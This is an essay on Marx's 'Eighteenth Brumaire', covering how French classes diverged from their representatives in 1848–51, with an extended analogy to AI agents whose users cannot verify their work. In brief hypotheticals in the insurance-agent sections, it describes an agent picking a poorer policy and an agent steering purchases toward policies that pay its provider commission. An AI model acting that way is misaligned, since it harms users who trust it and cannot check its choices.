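# Marx on Representatives Who Diverge from the Represented, and AI Agents Whose Users Cannot Check Them

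## What was Marx explaining, and what does an AI agent do for a user?

*The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* is a short book by Karl Marx about the fall of the Second French Republic, published in New York in 1852. The title refers to 18 Brumaire of the French revolutionary calendar, or 9 November 1799, when Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in France. On 2 December 1851 his nephew Louis, the elected president, also seized power. Marx wanted to know how a country of thirty-six million people could let this happen, and much of his answer concerns representatives, people or parties who act or speak in the name of others. The bourgeoisie (for Marx, the owners of large estates, banks and factories) abandoned the politicians who spoke for it. The peasants, the largest class in the country, backed a ruler who in Marx's view did little for them.

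An AI agent is also a representative, at least in the limited sense that it acts on someone's behalf. People now give AI agents tasks that they could not easily do themselves and often could not check. Like the representatives Marx described, these agents may diverge from the people they act for, and those people may go on supporting them anyway. Whether Marx's explanation helps here depends on how it works, and understanding that requires knowing the history he was explaining.

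### From the February revolution to the coup

Until 1848 France was a monarchy under Louis Philippe. Only about 240,000 men could vote in 1846, according to a textbook from the French school publisher Nathan. In 1847 the king's opponents held a series of gatherings to demand wider suffrage. The government banned the last of them, in Paris, and the ban set off the revolution of February 1848. The king fled, the opposition proclaimed a republic, and on 2 March the new government gave the vote to men over 21, but not to women. This raised the electorate to roughly nine million.

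The Paris workers expected the republic to address unemployment. The government promised a right to work and opened National Workshops, which soon had more applicants than jobs. Ohio University's *June Days (June 22-26, 1848)* gives the rates as two francs for workers, one and a half for those the workshops could not employ, and 12 sous for women, which was barely enough for food. The first national elections had returned an Assembly far more conservative than Paris. On 21 June a decree abolished the workshops and ordered unemployed men from the provinces to go home. Four days of street fighting, known as the June Days, followed until General Cavaignac, whom the Assembly had given dictatorial powers, crushed the rising. By Marx's count, the victors killed more than three thousand insurgents and deported fifteen thousand without trial.

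Marx saw the June Days as a war between two classes, a claim historians have been able to check. Charles Tilly and Lynn Lees classified the insurgents by trade, by district and by membership of the workshops, the National Guard and the workers' societies. Age of Revolutions' *Choosing June* (2021) reports that they found more varied occupations than Marx's account suggests, but still judged Marx "essentially right" about the two classes. Their findings support the class reading of this one episode but don't settle whether the rest of the book is right.

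The constitution of 1848 then set up two elected powers with little to hold them together, an Assembly of 750 deputies and a president. Voters chose the president directly for four years, and he could not stand again. He appointed ministers and had the army behind him. Marx noticed that the Assembly could remove the president lawfully, but the president could remove the Assembly only by breaking the constitution.

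In the presidential election of December 1848, Louis Bonaparte won 5.4 million votes, about 74 per cent, against just under 20 per cent for Cavaignac. Marx calls the result a reaction of the peasants, who had had to pay for the February revolution, against everyone else. The French university library BU Paris Nanterre describes a mixed electorate of country people, local notables and urban workers. This only partly corrects Marx, who also says that the army approved, the big bourgeoisie hoped for a bridge back to monarchy, and workers and shopkeepers wanted to punish Cavaignac. Marx later calls Bonaparte the peasants' representative, but his support was broader than that, and no one president could have satisfied all the reasons people had for voting for him.

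Elections in May 1849 gave a large majority to the Party of Order, a coalition of royalists who for the time being governed a republic. In March 1850, Paris voters filled all the city's vacant seats with left-wing candidates, one of whom had taken part in the June 1848 insurrection. The majority responded with the electoral law of 31 May 1850, which raised the residence requirement for voting from six months to three years. Marx adds that workers had to prove their residence with a certificate from their employers. That May, the Spectator summarised the minister's argument that the six-month rule handed elections to "a floating mass" with no stake in local interests. Marx and a textbook, Nathan (2019), both report that the law removed about three million men from the rolls, out of some ten million.

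Bonaparte had signed this law. Macmillan's *France's Second Republic*, a college textbook, explains that in return he hoped for money to pay his personal debts and a constitutional change that would let him run again. In July 1851 deputies voted for the change by 446 to 278, but it failed because the constitution required a three-quarters majority. Bonaparte then reversed his position on the suffrage, and in November a minister read the Assembly a message asking it to repeal the law. According to the report in Dickens Journals Online, the president denied any personal interest and pointed to his conduct over the past three years. The Assembly refused by 355 votes to 348, which let him pose as the defender of voters he had helped to exclude.

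On the night of 1–2 December 1851, Bonaparte's men arrested leading deputies, and troops occupied the parliament building. Posters announced the end of the Assembly and the return of universal male suffrage. Resistance in Paris was fairly weak because, as Nathan puts it, the workers did not want to defend the regime that had repressed them in June 1848. It was stronger in the countryside of the south-east and centre, which counts against the view that the peasants were simply Bonapartist. On 20 and 21 December the government held a plebiscite on whether Bonaparte should keep power and write a new constitution. The official count was 7.48 million for and 647,000 against. But the authorities printed only "yes" ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote "no" had to bring his own, and opponents such as Victor Hugo disputed both the count and the freedom of the vote. The figure is some evidence of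 support for Bonaparte, but nobody can say how strong. A year later he became Emperor Napoleon III.

### Who spoke for whom

Marx pairs nearly every political group in this story with a class. These pairings come from his theory, and many of the politicians would have rejected them.

| The represented | Their representatives | Where things stood by the coup |
|---|---|---|
| Large landowners | Legitimists, who wanted the Bourbon kings back; one wing of the Party of Order | At odds with the other wing, then under arrest |
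| Bankers, industrialists, big merchants | Orleanists, loyal to Louis Philippe's family; the other wing | Under arrest, with much of their own class behind Bonaparte |
| Shopkeepers and small producers | The Montagne, democratic and socialist deputies under Ledru-Rollin | Weak since June 1849, when it lost its leaders |
| Paris workers | Socialist leaders, later in alliance with the Montagne | Weak since the defeat of June 1848 |
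| Small-holding peasants | Louis Bonaparte | In possession of the state |

Two groups fit the scheme badly. One was the moderate republicans around the newspaper *National*, who ran the country for the second half of 1848. Marx says they had no shared economic interest and calls them a clique of writers, lawyers, officers and officials. The other was Bonaparte's personal following, the Society of December 10, which Marx assigns to the "lumpenproletariat", people on the margins of every class who lived by odd jobs, crime or patronage.

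Marx wrote the book in London, where he had been living for nearly two and a half years when the coup came, according to the editors' commentary in the French edition, *Le 18 Brumaire de Louis Bonaparte*. Joseph Weydemeyer, a friend in New York, was planning a political weekly for January 1852 and wanted a history of the coup, so Marx sent him an article a week until the middle of February. The weekly fell through, but Weydemeyer printed the text that spring as the first issue of a monthly, *Die Revolution*, and a few hundred copies reached Germany. The book is therefore political journalism, written quickly for German-speaking readers and without archives. Marx finished it before the Empire existed, so its judgements about what Bonaparte would do for each class are partly forecasts.

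In his preface to the second edition, in 1869, Marx compared the book's explanation of the coup with two others. Victor Hugo had treated the coup as one man's crime, which Marx thought made Bonaparte look great by crediting him with so much power. The anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon had treated it as the outcome of earlier history and, in Marx's view, ended up making excuses for Bonaparte. Marx claimed to show instead how the class struggle created conditions in which "a grotesque mediocrity" could "play a hero's part". His explanation rests on those conditions, and something similar might well have happened with a different adventurer in Bonaparte's place.

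That preference for conditions over culprits makes the book tempting for people who think about AI. When an agent serves its user badly, one can blame the model or the company, but one can also ask what in the user's position allows the bad service to continue.

### An agent that buys insurance

An AI agent is a system, built on an AI model, that acts for someone with little step-by-step direction. The model alone only produces output in response to input. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds software that passes it web pages, files and the user's instructions, gives it tools to run code, click buttons or send a payment, and usually provides some memory and routines for checking its work. The model selects an action, the software carries it out and returns the result as new input, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished.

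In late 2026 people use agents to write and test software, research questions across many websites, fill in forms, negotiate and shop. A person usually still chooses the task, but the agent decides how to carry it out, which can involve a great many decisions. A third party, the provider, trains the model or runs the agent and has its own business interests.

Someone whose home insurance is about to run out might tell an agent to find a good policy and buy it. The agent reads the old policy, asks a few questions about the house, collects quotes, compares the terms, picks a policy, pays, and sends back a short summary. The user can check within a minute that there is a policy, that the address is right, and whether the price went up, but mostly can't check whether it was the right policy.

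Suppose the agent had to choose between two insurance policies. One costs £300 a year and excludes damage from slow leaks. The other costs £340 and covers it. If a slow leak has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year and costs £12,000 to repair, the extra cover is worth £60 a year on average (12,000 divided by 200) and costs £40. The more expensive policy is the better buy for most households, especially those that couldn't find £12,000 quickly. Now suppose the agent bought the cheaper one. In 199 years out of 200, the user would see only a £40 saving. After ten years, about 95% of such users would have had no leak and no reason to complain. Experience would therefore mislead most of them about the agent's choice, though it teaches people a lot about restaurants and plumbers.

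When the insurer rejects their claim, the unlucky five learn only that their policy had an exclusion. They don't find out whether a better policy was on sale, whether the agent noticed the exclusion and gave it little weight, or whether the provider earns a commission from that insurer. Their own instruction may also have been at fault, if they asked for something cheap. To answer these questions, they would need to know roughly what an insurance broker knows, and people who know that have less need of the agent. Economists call services like this credence goods, because the buyer cannot judge their quality even after receiving them.

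This problem is not unique to AI, since a human broker can sell the same bad policy to the same contented customer. The problem also doesn't show that agents choose badly, which is a question for experiments. But it does mean that a user's staying with an agent is weak evidence of good service, because a satisfied user who renews through the same agent every year may have an excellent agent or a poor one.

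### What a comparison has to show

An AI agent whose users can't check its work resembles Louis Bonaparte in 1851, since both act for people who can't judge what is done in their name and both get their approval anyway. Marx would have judged this comparison harshly. In the same 1869 preface, he attacks the idea of "Caesarism", then fashionable in Germany, which treated rulers like Bonaparte as modern versions of Julius Caesar. Both men overturned a republic with an army behind them and a popular following, but Marx objects that the underlying struggles were of different kinds. In Rome the free rich fought the free poor, all of them within a privileged minority, while the slaves who did most of the productive work took no part. Marx borrows the economist Sismondi's remark that the Roman proletariat lived at society's expense, whereas modern society lives at the expense of the proletariat.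 With conditions so different, Marx concludes, the political figures they produce have no more in common than the Archbishop of Canterbury has with the High Priest Samuel.

The conclusion is too strong because it follows only if economic conditions determine nearly everything about political figures. A reader can doubt that and still think Caesar and Bonaparte had something in common, such as a popular following they could turn against a senate or a parliament. But the passage also contains a more modest principle that doesn't depend on Marx's theory of history. If certain conditions explain why something happened in one place, the explanation applies elsewhere only if those conditions, or others that play the same role, are present there too. Similar results are not enough, because different causes can produce them.

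Marx did not follow this rule closely. The book opens with the remark that great events happen twice, first as tragedy and then as farce, and it makes comparisons throughout. The third chapter casts the Pope as Samuel and Bonaparte as a would-be King David. But the first chapter does distinguish comparisons that help from those that get in the way. The revolutionaries of 1789 modelled themselves on the Romans while they abolished feudalism. Those of 1848, in Marx's account, did little more than imitate the men of 1789.

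The philosopher Rebecca Comay builds on this side of the book in *Lumpendialectic*, an essay in the summer 2026 issue of *Radical Philosophy*, and finds in it "a robust theory of analogy". She sees an analogy as an intervention, not a neutral verdict on the past. It can reveal connections and create solidarity between people who had not seen themselves as having anything in common, but it can also go stale and oversimplify what it compares. On this view, an analogy's truth is different from its correctness as a statement. Comay is wary of one popular current use of the *Brumaire*, the comparison of Donald Trump with Louis Bonaparte, because the spectacle of the man draws attention away from the forces that support him, not because the likeness is poor.

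Comay is surely right that comparisons affect the people who make them. Calling the users of AI agents the new peasants suggests that they are backward and a little gullible before anyone has checked whether they are. But a comparison meant to explain why users stay with a bad agent must be correct as well as stirring, and the stricter rule of 1869 is the better guide for that purpose.

That rule requires finding the cause in each case and checking whether it is the same. An insurance buyer with a broker's knowledge would avoid most of the difficulty. It is much less clear that better information would have helped French peasants in 1851, since Marx attributes their weakness largely to their isolation from one another. If both diagnoses are right, the two cases have different causes despite their resemblance, and Marx's explanation does not extend to users of AI agents. But if isolation also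 matters for users, for example because no single household can see a pattern that would be plain in the records of ten thousand, some of his explanation may apply to them.

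## How did the shopkeepers and the bourgeoisie come apart from their representatives?

Isolation can't be the whole explanation, because two classes that were not isolated also broke with their representatives. The shopkeepers of Paris lived close together, served side by side in the National Guard (a part-time citizen militia), and had newspapers and a large party in parliament. The bourgeoisie had all of these and the stock exchange. The shopkeepers and their deputies failed each other within a few days in June 1849. The bourgeoisie broke with its deputies over most of 1851, and by the end it was applauding Louis Bonaparte, who was about to imprison them.

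### Deputies who need not be shopkeepers

When the new Assembly met on 28 May 1849, the Montagne looked strong. By Marx's count it had more than 200 of the 750 votes, including almost all the deputies from Paris, and it had a following in the countryside and the army. Five departments had elected its leader, Alexandre Ledru-Rollin. Shopkeepers and small producers, the class Marx calls the petty bourgeoisie, had helped to put down the workers in June 1848 and felt badly rewarded for it. They moved closer to the workers, and early in 1849 the Montagne, which represented them, agreed a joint programme with the socialist leaders. The programme removed the revolutionary aim from the workers' demands and added a social aim to the democrats' demands, which had been purely political. It proposed to use democratic institutions to soften the conflict between capital and wage labour without abolishing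 either.

Marx thinks the plan to bring capital and labor into harmony was a shopkeepers' plan, whoever proposed it. He says the deputies might be as far from shopkeepers in education and social position as heaven is from earth, but they represented shopkeepers because their thinking didn't go beyond the limits of shopkeepers' lives. A shopkeeper owns a little capital and also works for his living, so he has something in common with both sides, and harmony between them seems to him the obvious solution. The deputies reached the same solution through theory. Marx adds that the political and literary representatives of any class are related to it in the same way.

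For Marx, a person represents a class if his thinking leads him to the same problems and solutions that interest and position lead its members to in practice, and if he gets no further than they do. He need not share their occupation, like them, or be elected by them. He can also be sincere. Marx says the petty bourgeoisie believes that the conditions of its own emancipation are the only ones that can save society as a whole, and he warns against the idea that it sets out to impose a selfish interest. A deputy could therefore believe he speaks for all mankind and still represent shopkeepers.

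The condition is hard to test, though, because Marx infers the limits of the deputies' minds largely from their programme. If every programme of compromise counts as a shopkeepers' programme, the match is guaranteed. The deputies' actions under pressure are more informative.

### The march of 13 June

In the spring of 1849 French troops attacked Rome, where republicans had driven out the Pope. Article 5 of the French constitution forbade using force against the liberty of another people, and Article 54 required the Assembly's consent for war. On 11 June Ledru-Rollin moved to impeach Bonaparte and his ministers, and in the heat of debate threatened to defend the constitution by force of arms. The Assembly rejected the motion the next day, and the Montagne walked out. On 13 June some of its deputies proclaimed that the president and his ministers had put themselves outside the constitution,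 and National Guards marched through Paris in uniform but unarmed. The marchers scattered when they met the troops of General Changarnier, the royalists' commander. Some of the Montagne's deputies fled abroad and others went on trial.

Marx finds the tactics incoherent. The party should not have called people to arms if it wanted to win in parliament, and once it had called them, it should not have sent them into the street unarmed. He traces the mistake to the outlook that deputies and shopkeepers shared. Someone who stands between two classes easily imagines that he is above their conflict. The democrats believed that they and the whole nation, apart from a privileged few, formed one "people", so they saw no need to ask what each class wanted or to count their own forces. They took soldiers' votes as a sign that the army would revolt, even though revolting over this issue meant siding with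 the Romans against French troops. They also expected workers whom the National Guard had fought a year earlier to help them respond to a breach of a constitution that democratic newspapers had called botched.

This explains rather well why the deputies overestimated their support, but less well why so few people came. In *The 13th of June*, written that same month, Marx gave more weight to the workers' memory of how the Montagne had deserted them in June 1848. He also mentioned the cholera then raging in the working-class districts, which had nothing to do with the limits of the deputies' thinking.

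The shopkeepers and their deputies had fair complaints about each other. Guardsmen stayed at home, or turned up and obstructed the building of barricades. Most of the Montagne refused to sign their colleagues' proclamation, and the army allies the deputies had promised never appeared. Afterwards, as Marx puts it, the leaders could accuse the people of desertion and the people could accuse the leaders of humbug. But both groups had wanted the same thing, and nearly all of them stopped short of fighting for it. By Marx's condition, the deputies represented the shopkeepers on 13 June as well as they ever had, but this did not help the shopkeepers, because their shared limits led both groups to make the same mistakes.

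The shopkeepers' quarrel with their deputies did not last either. According to the fourth chapter of the *18th Brumaire*, shopkeepers joined the workers in voting for the left-wing candidates who swept Paris in March 1850. Support for the deputies had collapsed and recovered within nine months, though their behavior had hardly changed. After June 1849 the deputies had consoled themselves with the thought that if anyone dared to attack universal suffrage, they would show what they were made of. When the majority did attack it in May 1850, they urged calm and lawful conduct and handed the president a protest.

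### A class turns on its own politicians

By January 1851 the Party of Order was losing a fight with Bonaparte for control of the army. Bonaparte dismissed Changarnier, and on 18 January the Assembly responded by passing a motion of no confidence in the ministers, by 415 votes to 286. The Party of Order could no longer win such a vote without the republicans and the Montagne, who were glad to see Changarnier go. Marx points out that the motion therefore couldn't mention him.

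The vote angered many of the people the royalist deputies were supposed to represent. Marx notes that constituents in the industrial districts publicly reproved Adolphe Thiers, the leading Orleanist, and several of his colleagues. They objected above all to the coalition with the Montagne, which they regarded as treason to order. This is Marx's most direct evidence, since the critics named both the deputies and the offence.

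The bankers had sided with Bonaparte earlier. They kept part of their capital in government securities, whose price fell at any sign of disturbance, and one of their own, Achille Fould, had been Bonaparte's finance minister. On 29 November 1851, three days before the coup, the London *Economist* called Bonaparte "the guardian of order".

Marx reads too much into the position of the Department Councils, provincial bodies in which the big bourgeoisie sat. From late August they declared almost unanimously for revising the constitution, and he counts this as a declaration against parliament and for Bonaparte. But most deputies had also voted for revision, so the councils agreed with the Assembly's majority on this question.

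Marx has stronger evidence in the juries, which convicted journalists on bourgeois newspapers for attacking Bonaparte's ambitions or defending parliament's rights. The courts imposed ruinous fines and long prison terms, so a conviction had much more serious consequences than a speech. Since the jurors belonged to the same class as the newspapers, Marx sees the bourgeoisie punishing its own writers. But he doesn't say how many cases there were or how many ended in acquittal. Some jurors may simply have applied the press laws, which the Party of Order had itself made harsher.

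Marx also cites the applause Bonaparte received on 25 November, a week before the coup, when he gave medals to French industrialists who had won prizes at the London exhibition. Bonaparte said how great the republic could be if demagogues and "monarchist hallucinations" stopped disturbing it, and the newspaper report that Marx quotes records storms of clapping. The clapping is not very surprising, since the audience had come to collect prizes from the speaker, and a manufacturer could dislike royalist intrigue without wanting the Assembly closed by force. Marx adds that when the army shelled Paris on 4 December, most of the shells that hit private houses landed on the house of a Monsieur Sallandrouze, who had clapped the most. This is a good joke, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the audience.

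The trade slump matters more for the question of how the represented judge their representatives. French exports fell in February 1851, factories closed in March, and business did not pick up until the middle of October. Businessmen blamed the quarrel between the Assembly and the president. Marx thinks they were mostly wrong. England had no such quarrel, but its trade was in trouble in the same months, and its wool and silk industries suffered along with the French ones. The French recovery also began just as rumours of a coup were getting louder. Marx blames overproduction in 1849 and 1850, and swings in the price and supply of cotton, silk and wool. A large Liverpool trading house, looking back on the year, also blamed overtrading.

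Marx allows that politics hurt some branches of business, and the October recovery proves little by itself, since trade can improve in spite of a political crisis. The comparison with England is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the bourgeoisie blamed its deputies for a slump they had not caused. At the start of the year, when trade was still good, the bourgeoisie had already complained that parliamentary struggles might spoil it. Since it blamed the deputies whether trade was good or bad, they could not have cleared themselves by pointing to trade figures.

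This is decent evidence that many businessmen had lost patience with the Assembly, but not that the whole class agreed. Marx himself describes a section that hoped to replace Bonaparte lawfully with Cavaignac in 1852 and wanted the deputies to keep quiet until then. Provincial Legitimists thought their leaders had abandoned their principles, while the businessmen thought theirs were clinging to principles that had become useless. Marx also chose his examples to condemn the class, and a less hostile writer might well have found others.

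### What the deputies were defending

Marx despised the Party of Order, but he argued that its deputies understood their class's interest better than the class did. He started from the division between landowners, who had governed under the Bourbons, and owners of capital, who had governed under Louis Philippe. Any king would put one group above the other, but in a parliamentary republic they could govern together. Marx therefore called the republic "the unavoidable condition of their common rule".

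The royalists' behaviour supports Marx on this point. In 1849, 1850 and 1851 a deputy called Creton proposed ending the exile of the two royal families, and each time the largely royalist Assembly rejected the proposal. In 1851 some royalist leaders tried to unite the two claims to the throne, but they failed and split the party. So whatever the deputies who resisted Bonaparte felt about republics, they were defending the one through which their class ruled. Marx thought the businessmen who wanted peace and quiet were giving up that rule for the sake of their private affairs.

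The deputies defended parliament's power very badly. Marx says they suffered from "parliamentary cretinism", which made them live in an imaginary world and lose all memory and understanding of the real one. In one of his examples, a police commissioner called Yon reported that members of Bonaparte's Society of December 10 were planning to murder Changarnier and the Assembly's president. The deputies could have opened an inquiry into the society, but instead they argued with the interior minister about who could appoint and dismiss Yon, and finally dismissed him themselves. In January 1851, while Changarnier still had his command, they had the legal power to call up troops under him, but their leaders went to the Élysée palace to reason with Bonaparte. They then treated the vote of 18 January as a victory over the president, though it removed only his ministers.

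A manufacturer with an idle factory understandably took all this for squabbling, since the deputies kept the peace when everybody expected a battle and attacked when everybody thought the matter was over. But his own class's demand for quiet had helped to produce the pettiness it held against them. A serious fight with Bonaparte would have meant appealing to the people, many of whom the deputies had just deprived of the vote. According to Marx, the deputies were afraid of starting another revolution and of looking like troublemakers to their own class. They therefore avoided the large issues and took out their anger on small ones.

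The bourgeoisie was as well informed and organised as any class in France, yet if Marx is right, it disowned its representatives while they were defending its power. A loss of support therefore doesn't prove that representatives have diverged from the people they represent. Similarly, a household may drop a good insurance agent. If every insurer raises prices by a fifth, the household may well blame the agent who bought its policy for the larger bill, much as French businessmen blamed the Assembly for a slump that had also reached England.

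All this depends on Marx being right about where the interest of the bourgeoisie lay, and he wavers on that. In the fourth chapter of the *18th Brumaire* he argues that parliamentary rule had become dangerous to the people it served. A parliament works by debate, the debate spreads to newspapers and bars, and eventually the majority outside wants to decide things too. The bourgeoisie therefore had to give up political power to keep its property safe, or in his words, "in order to save its purse it must forfeit the crown". If so, the businessmen who cheered Bonaparte understood their position quite well, and the deputies were the ones who had diverged. Two chapters later Marx says the same choice sacrificed the general interest of the class to the "most sordid private interests". A class can have an interest in both its property and its political power, but Marx offers no real argument for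 putting power first, so he hasn't settled whether the deputies or the businessmen diverged from the interest of their class.

### Can a party stand for a class at all?

Some readers of Marx see a deeper difficulty in the idea that a party carries the interests of a class into politics. The sociologist Bob Jessop (2002), in *The Political Scene and the Politics of Representation*, argues that even in the *Brumaire* parties never correspond one to one with classes. He points to the moderate republicans of the *National*, who were not united by any economic interest. Jessop thinks Marx began by matching parties to classes and moved, over successive instalments, towards treating politics as a stage with effects of its own. The actors need a language and a role that their audience will accept, and the rules of parliament make some moves possible and others pointless. Parliamentary cretinism is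 one thing that can happen on this stage. Economic interests still matter in this reading, but they don't determine what the actors do.

Jessop also reads Marx as suggesting that the gap between politics and class closes in a crisis, because a threatened class unites. The events of 1851 only partly fit this. Many businessmen united behind Bonaparte, while their deputies split into ever smaller groups.

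Others whom Jessop surveys go further. Barry Hindess and Paul Hirst hold that no mechanism ensures that politics reflects class interests, so it is a mistake to look for hidden economic forces behind it. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether the deputies of 1851 served the real interest of the bourgeoisie. Sandy Petrey and Peter Stallybrass read Marx as saying that political language helps to create the identities and interests it appears to describe. Dominick LaCapra and Claude Lefort, among others, take political identities and language seriously but still ask how they make economic interests harder to pursue. The historian Ido de Haan (2018) also reads the book as an argument that class does not fully determine history, and quotes Terrell Carver, who calls Marx "a pioneer analyst of the politics of representation".

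The view that seems to fit the evidence best is a more moderate one, that some interests exist before anyone represents them, while representatives help to shape others, such as the interest of landowners and capitalists in ruling jointly. In *La política como representación en Marx*, the political scientist Edwin Cruz Rodriguez (2014) compares class interests to a script from which representatives improvise. A banker did not need a politician to tell him that he wanted his bonds to keep their value. But the French bourgeoisie also had interests that conflicted. It filled thousands of paid posts in the state, so it had an interest in a large administration. It also had an interest in a parliament that could control the president, and a large administration made the president stronger. A deputy couldn't serve both interests fully, so somebody had to decide which came first.

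Balsa (2019), in *Reflexiones en torno a la cuestión de la representación*, separates three senses of "represent" in the *Brumaire*. A representative can stand in for people who let him do so, defend their interests, or help to construct those interests. In 1851 the bourgeoisie stopped letting its deputies stand in for it, though on Marx's account they went on defending its interests.

It is also unclear whether these deputies met the condition in chapter III, which Marx says holds generally, that representatives do not get beyond the limits of their class. They defended their class's political power after much of the class had stopped caring about it, which seems to go beyond those limits. One could reply that they stayed within the limits in a more important way, since they feared the people as much as any factory owner did and could not bring themselves to ask them for help. But this reply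 preserves the condition only by letting Marx choose which limits count.

### The limits of an AI agent

An AI agent doesn't have to be a householder to represent a household, just as a deputy didn't have to be a shopkeeper to represent shopkeepers. Marx's condition is that a representative's thinking stops at the same limits that the people represented meet in life. A household that needs insurance may have no £12,000 to spare, an old pipe under the kitchen floor, and nobody with a free evening to read a forty-page policy. The agent can read the policy in seconds. Its limits come from its training, its tools and the provider's rules, so it may give up at a website that blocks it or fail to ask about the pipe. The agent doesn't literally meet the condition, because it goes well past the point where the household stops and also stops at places that would give the household no trouble.

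The same model may act for a landlord in the morning and for his tenant in the afternoon, so whatever limits it brings to both jobs can't be the particular limits of either. It probably picked up some of the limits in the thinking of the people whose writing it learned from, shopkeepers and tenants among them. But an instruction can make it argue like a tenant, and another instruction can undo that. If Marx is right about the deputies of 1849, nobody could have talked them out of the shopkeepers' outlook so easily.

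For many tasks it is just as well that the agent doesn't share its user's limits. People use agents because they can't get further by themselves, and an agent with the household's limits would overlook the exclusion for slow leaks just as the household would. The Montagne shared its voters' limits and walked into a trap with them. But shared limits also give a representative some guidance. The household fears a £12,000 bill whenever it thinks about money, and a representative with the same fear would take it into account without being told. The agent has to learn of this fear from an instruction or a question, and someone who knows little about insurance may not realise it is worth mentioning.

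The condition may be more useful for finding out whom an agent does represent. Marx paid little attention to the deputies' talk of "the people" and looked at the solutions they never got beyond. Suppose that in thousands of purchases an agent never recommended a policy that paid its provider no commission, even when such a policy was clearly the best available. Its limits would be those of the provider's business, and by the standard of chapter III it would represent the provider, however helpful it seemed to each user.

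## Why did Marx think the peasants could not represent themselves?

The shopkeepers and the bourgeoisie fell out with their deputies, but Marx thought the small-holding peasants could not have had deputies of that kind at all. These peasants, families who owned and worked small plots of land, were the largest class in France. Marx makes this argument in the last chapter of the *18th Brumaire*, where he tries to explain which class supported the French state. The state employed half a million officials and kept about as many soldiers, but it no longer seemed to belong to any class, because Louis Bonaparte had just closed the parliament through which the bourgeoisie ruled. Marx did not believe a state could exist without the support of a class, and he concluded that the peasants supported this one.

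### A class in one sense only

Marx argues that the way peasants farm isolates them from one another. A family on a small plot grows most of its food and makes most of what it uses. Its neighbours do the same work, so they have little to exchange and no division of labour to bring them together. Poverty and bad roads also keep them at home. Marx says such a family lives more by exchange with nature than by dealings with society. A few score families make a village, a few score villages make a department, and the whole class forms by simple addition, "much as potatoes in a sack form a sack of potatoes".

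Marx's comparison of the peasants to a sack of potatoes describes the links between them. People often take it for a remark about their intelligence, which he is rude about elsewhere in the chapter. Potatoes are alike and lie close together, but they do nothing for one another, and only the sack makes them one object. Marx doesn't say what the sack stands for, though the state would fit well, given where his argument goes next.

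Marx considers the peasants a class insofar as millions of families live in conditions that separate their way of life, interests and culture from those of other classes and set them against those classes. But their ties are only local, and their common interests have produced no national bond or political organisation, so to that extent they are not a class. He concludes that they can't assert their class interest in their own name, in a parliament or anywhere else: "They cannot represent themselves, they must be represented." The German verb is *vertreten*, to stand in for someone, and the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak later based a well-known reading on this word choice.

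Marx thought peasants could not represent themselves because they could not act together. A peasant may know that his mortgage costs too much, and say so. But in Marx's view he can't agree on a demand with a million other debtors and send a deputy to Paris who will lose his seat if he drops that demand.

Marx's last claim is that the peasants' representative must also appear as their master, an unlimited power that protects them from the other classes and sends them "rain and sunshine ...". He hardly argues for this. He seems to think that people who can't protect themselves will want a protector strong enough to do it for them, and that without an organisation they have no means of giving him orders. A parliament is no use to such people, so their influence ends up in the executive. Marx explains their choice of this particular master by memory rather than isolation. The first Napoleon had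 confirmed the peasants in possession of the land they gained in the Revolution, and they believed that a man of the same name would bring the glory back.

### The peasants Bonaparte did not represent

Quotations usually stop where Marx says that the peasants' representative must also appear as their master, but he then raises an objection. After the coup, peasants rose in half of France, and the government of their supposed representative hunted down, imprisoned and deported them in great numbers. Marx answers that Bonaparte represents the conservative peasant, who wants to keep his plot and make it secure, and not the revolutionary peasant, who wants to get beyond it and would join the towns to overthrow the old order.

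Marx describes a modern and a traditional outlook struggling for control of the same class under the republic, rather than two fully separate groups of people. He says the bourgeoisie decided the outcome by force. It struck down the village schoolmasters who were competing with the priests, and deposed mayors who began to defy the prefects, the officials who ran each department for the central government. When peasants in several places rose against the army, the bourgeoisie punished them with sieges and executions. Afterwards it complained that the stupid masses had betrayed it to Bonaparte.

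This qualification weakens Marx's argument more than he admits. If small plots and bad roads had been enough to keep the peasants from organising, nobody would have needed to dismiss the schoolmasters. The dismissals suggest that the peasants were beginning to organise and that other people stopped them.

Marx may have thought too highly of the schoolmasters and mayors, however. Eugen Weber (1980), in *The Second Republic, Politics, and the Peasant*, reports that the republicans had themselves replaced mayors wholesale in the spring of 1848, so a mayor was often an appointee. A school inspector in the Pyrenees wrote in 1850 that most teachers there were republicans only because France was a republic. Weber, who is generally sceptical about peasant politics in this period, thinks the teachers' influence was slight.

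### What the peasants got

Representing the conservative peasant meant helping him keep his land, which Marx thought no ruler could do because the small plot had itself become the problem. Families had divided their land and borrowed against it until, Marx claimed, the interest French peasants paid on their mortgages equalled the interest on the whole British national debt. He gives no source for the figure. Napoleon I had repaid the peasants' taxes with plunder and new markets, but Louis Bonaparte offered them a larger bureaucracy that they had to pay for.

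Bonaparte's most direct offer of help to the peasants was a mortgage bank. But the government also wanted to use it to make money from the estates it had confiscated from the Orleans family. According to Marx, no capitalist would accept that condition, so the bank "remains a mere decree". He thought the bank would have harmed the peasants even if it had opened, because mortgage banks would drive them further into debt and speed up the concentration of land in fewer hands.

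Some readers have concluded that "represent" is the wrong word here. Balsa cites the sociologist Göran Therborn, who says Marx plays on the word's ambiguity. In Therborn's view, Marx knew that Bonaparte did not promote the peasants' interests, and meant only that they supported him. That is a fair reading of the passage about the bank, though it leaves out the protection the peasants were supposedly looking for.

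Marx also judged Bonaparte very early. He was writing at the start of 1852, when a new bank had hardly had time to lend anything. But the government did give the peasants something right after the coup. Weber notes that it cancelled fines and pending sentences for offences against the forest laws, which restricted where villagers could cut wood and graze animals. A prosecutor had reported that people in the Hautes-Alpes thought about little except woods, pastures and flocks. A family that owed a fine may well have cared more about having it cancelled than about a mortgage bank.

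The peasants' lives did improve over the following two decades. Gaboriaux (2013), in *The Other “People”*, says that the Empire's opponents refused to see these gains. Her essay doesn't establish how much of the improvement the regime caused, but it makes the claim that "he did little for them" much safer for the winter of 1852 than for the whole reign.

### Reasons to vote for a Bonaparte

According to *The first French presidential election* (2016), about 7.5 million of the ten million registered men voted in December 1848. Bonaparte received 5,434,226 votes, which is just over half the number of registered voters. Cavaignac received 1,448,107, and Ledru-Rollin, the leader of the Montagne, only 370,119.

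The peasants provided most of Bonaparte's majority, as the historian Frederick de Luna says, but he had strong support in every class, and in Paris he did best in the working-class districts. This is a problem for Marx's explanation, because Paris workers did not live on self-sufficient plots, and they had clubs, workshops and a recent history of fighting side by side. If they could vote for Bonaparte without being isolated, so could peasants. Isolation may still have played a part in the countryside, but the vote isn't evidence that it did.

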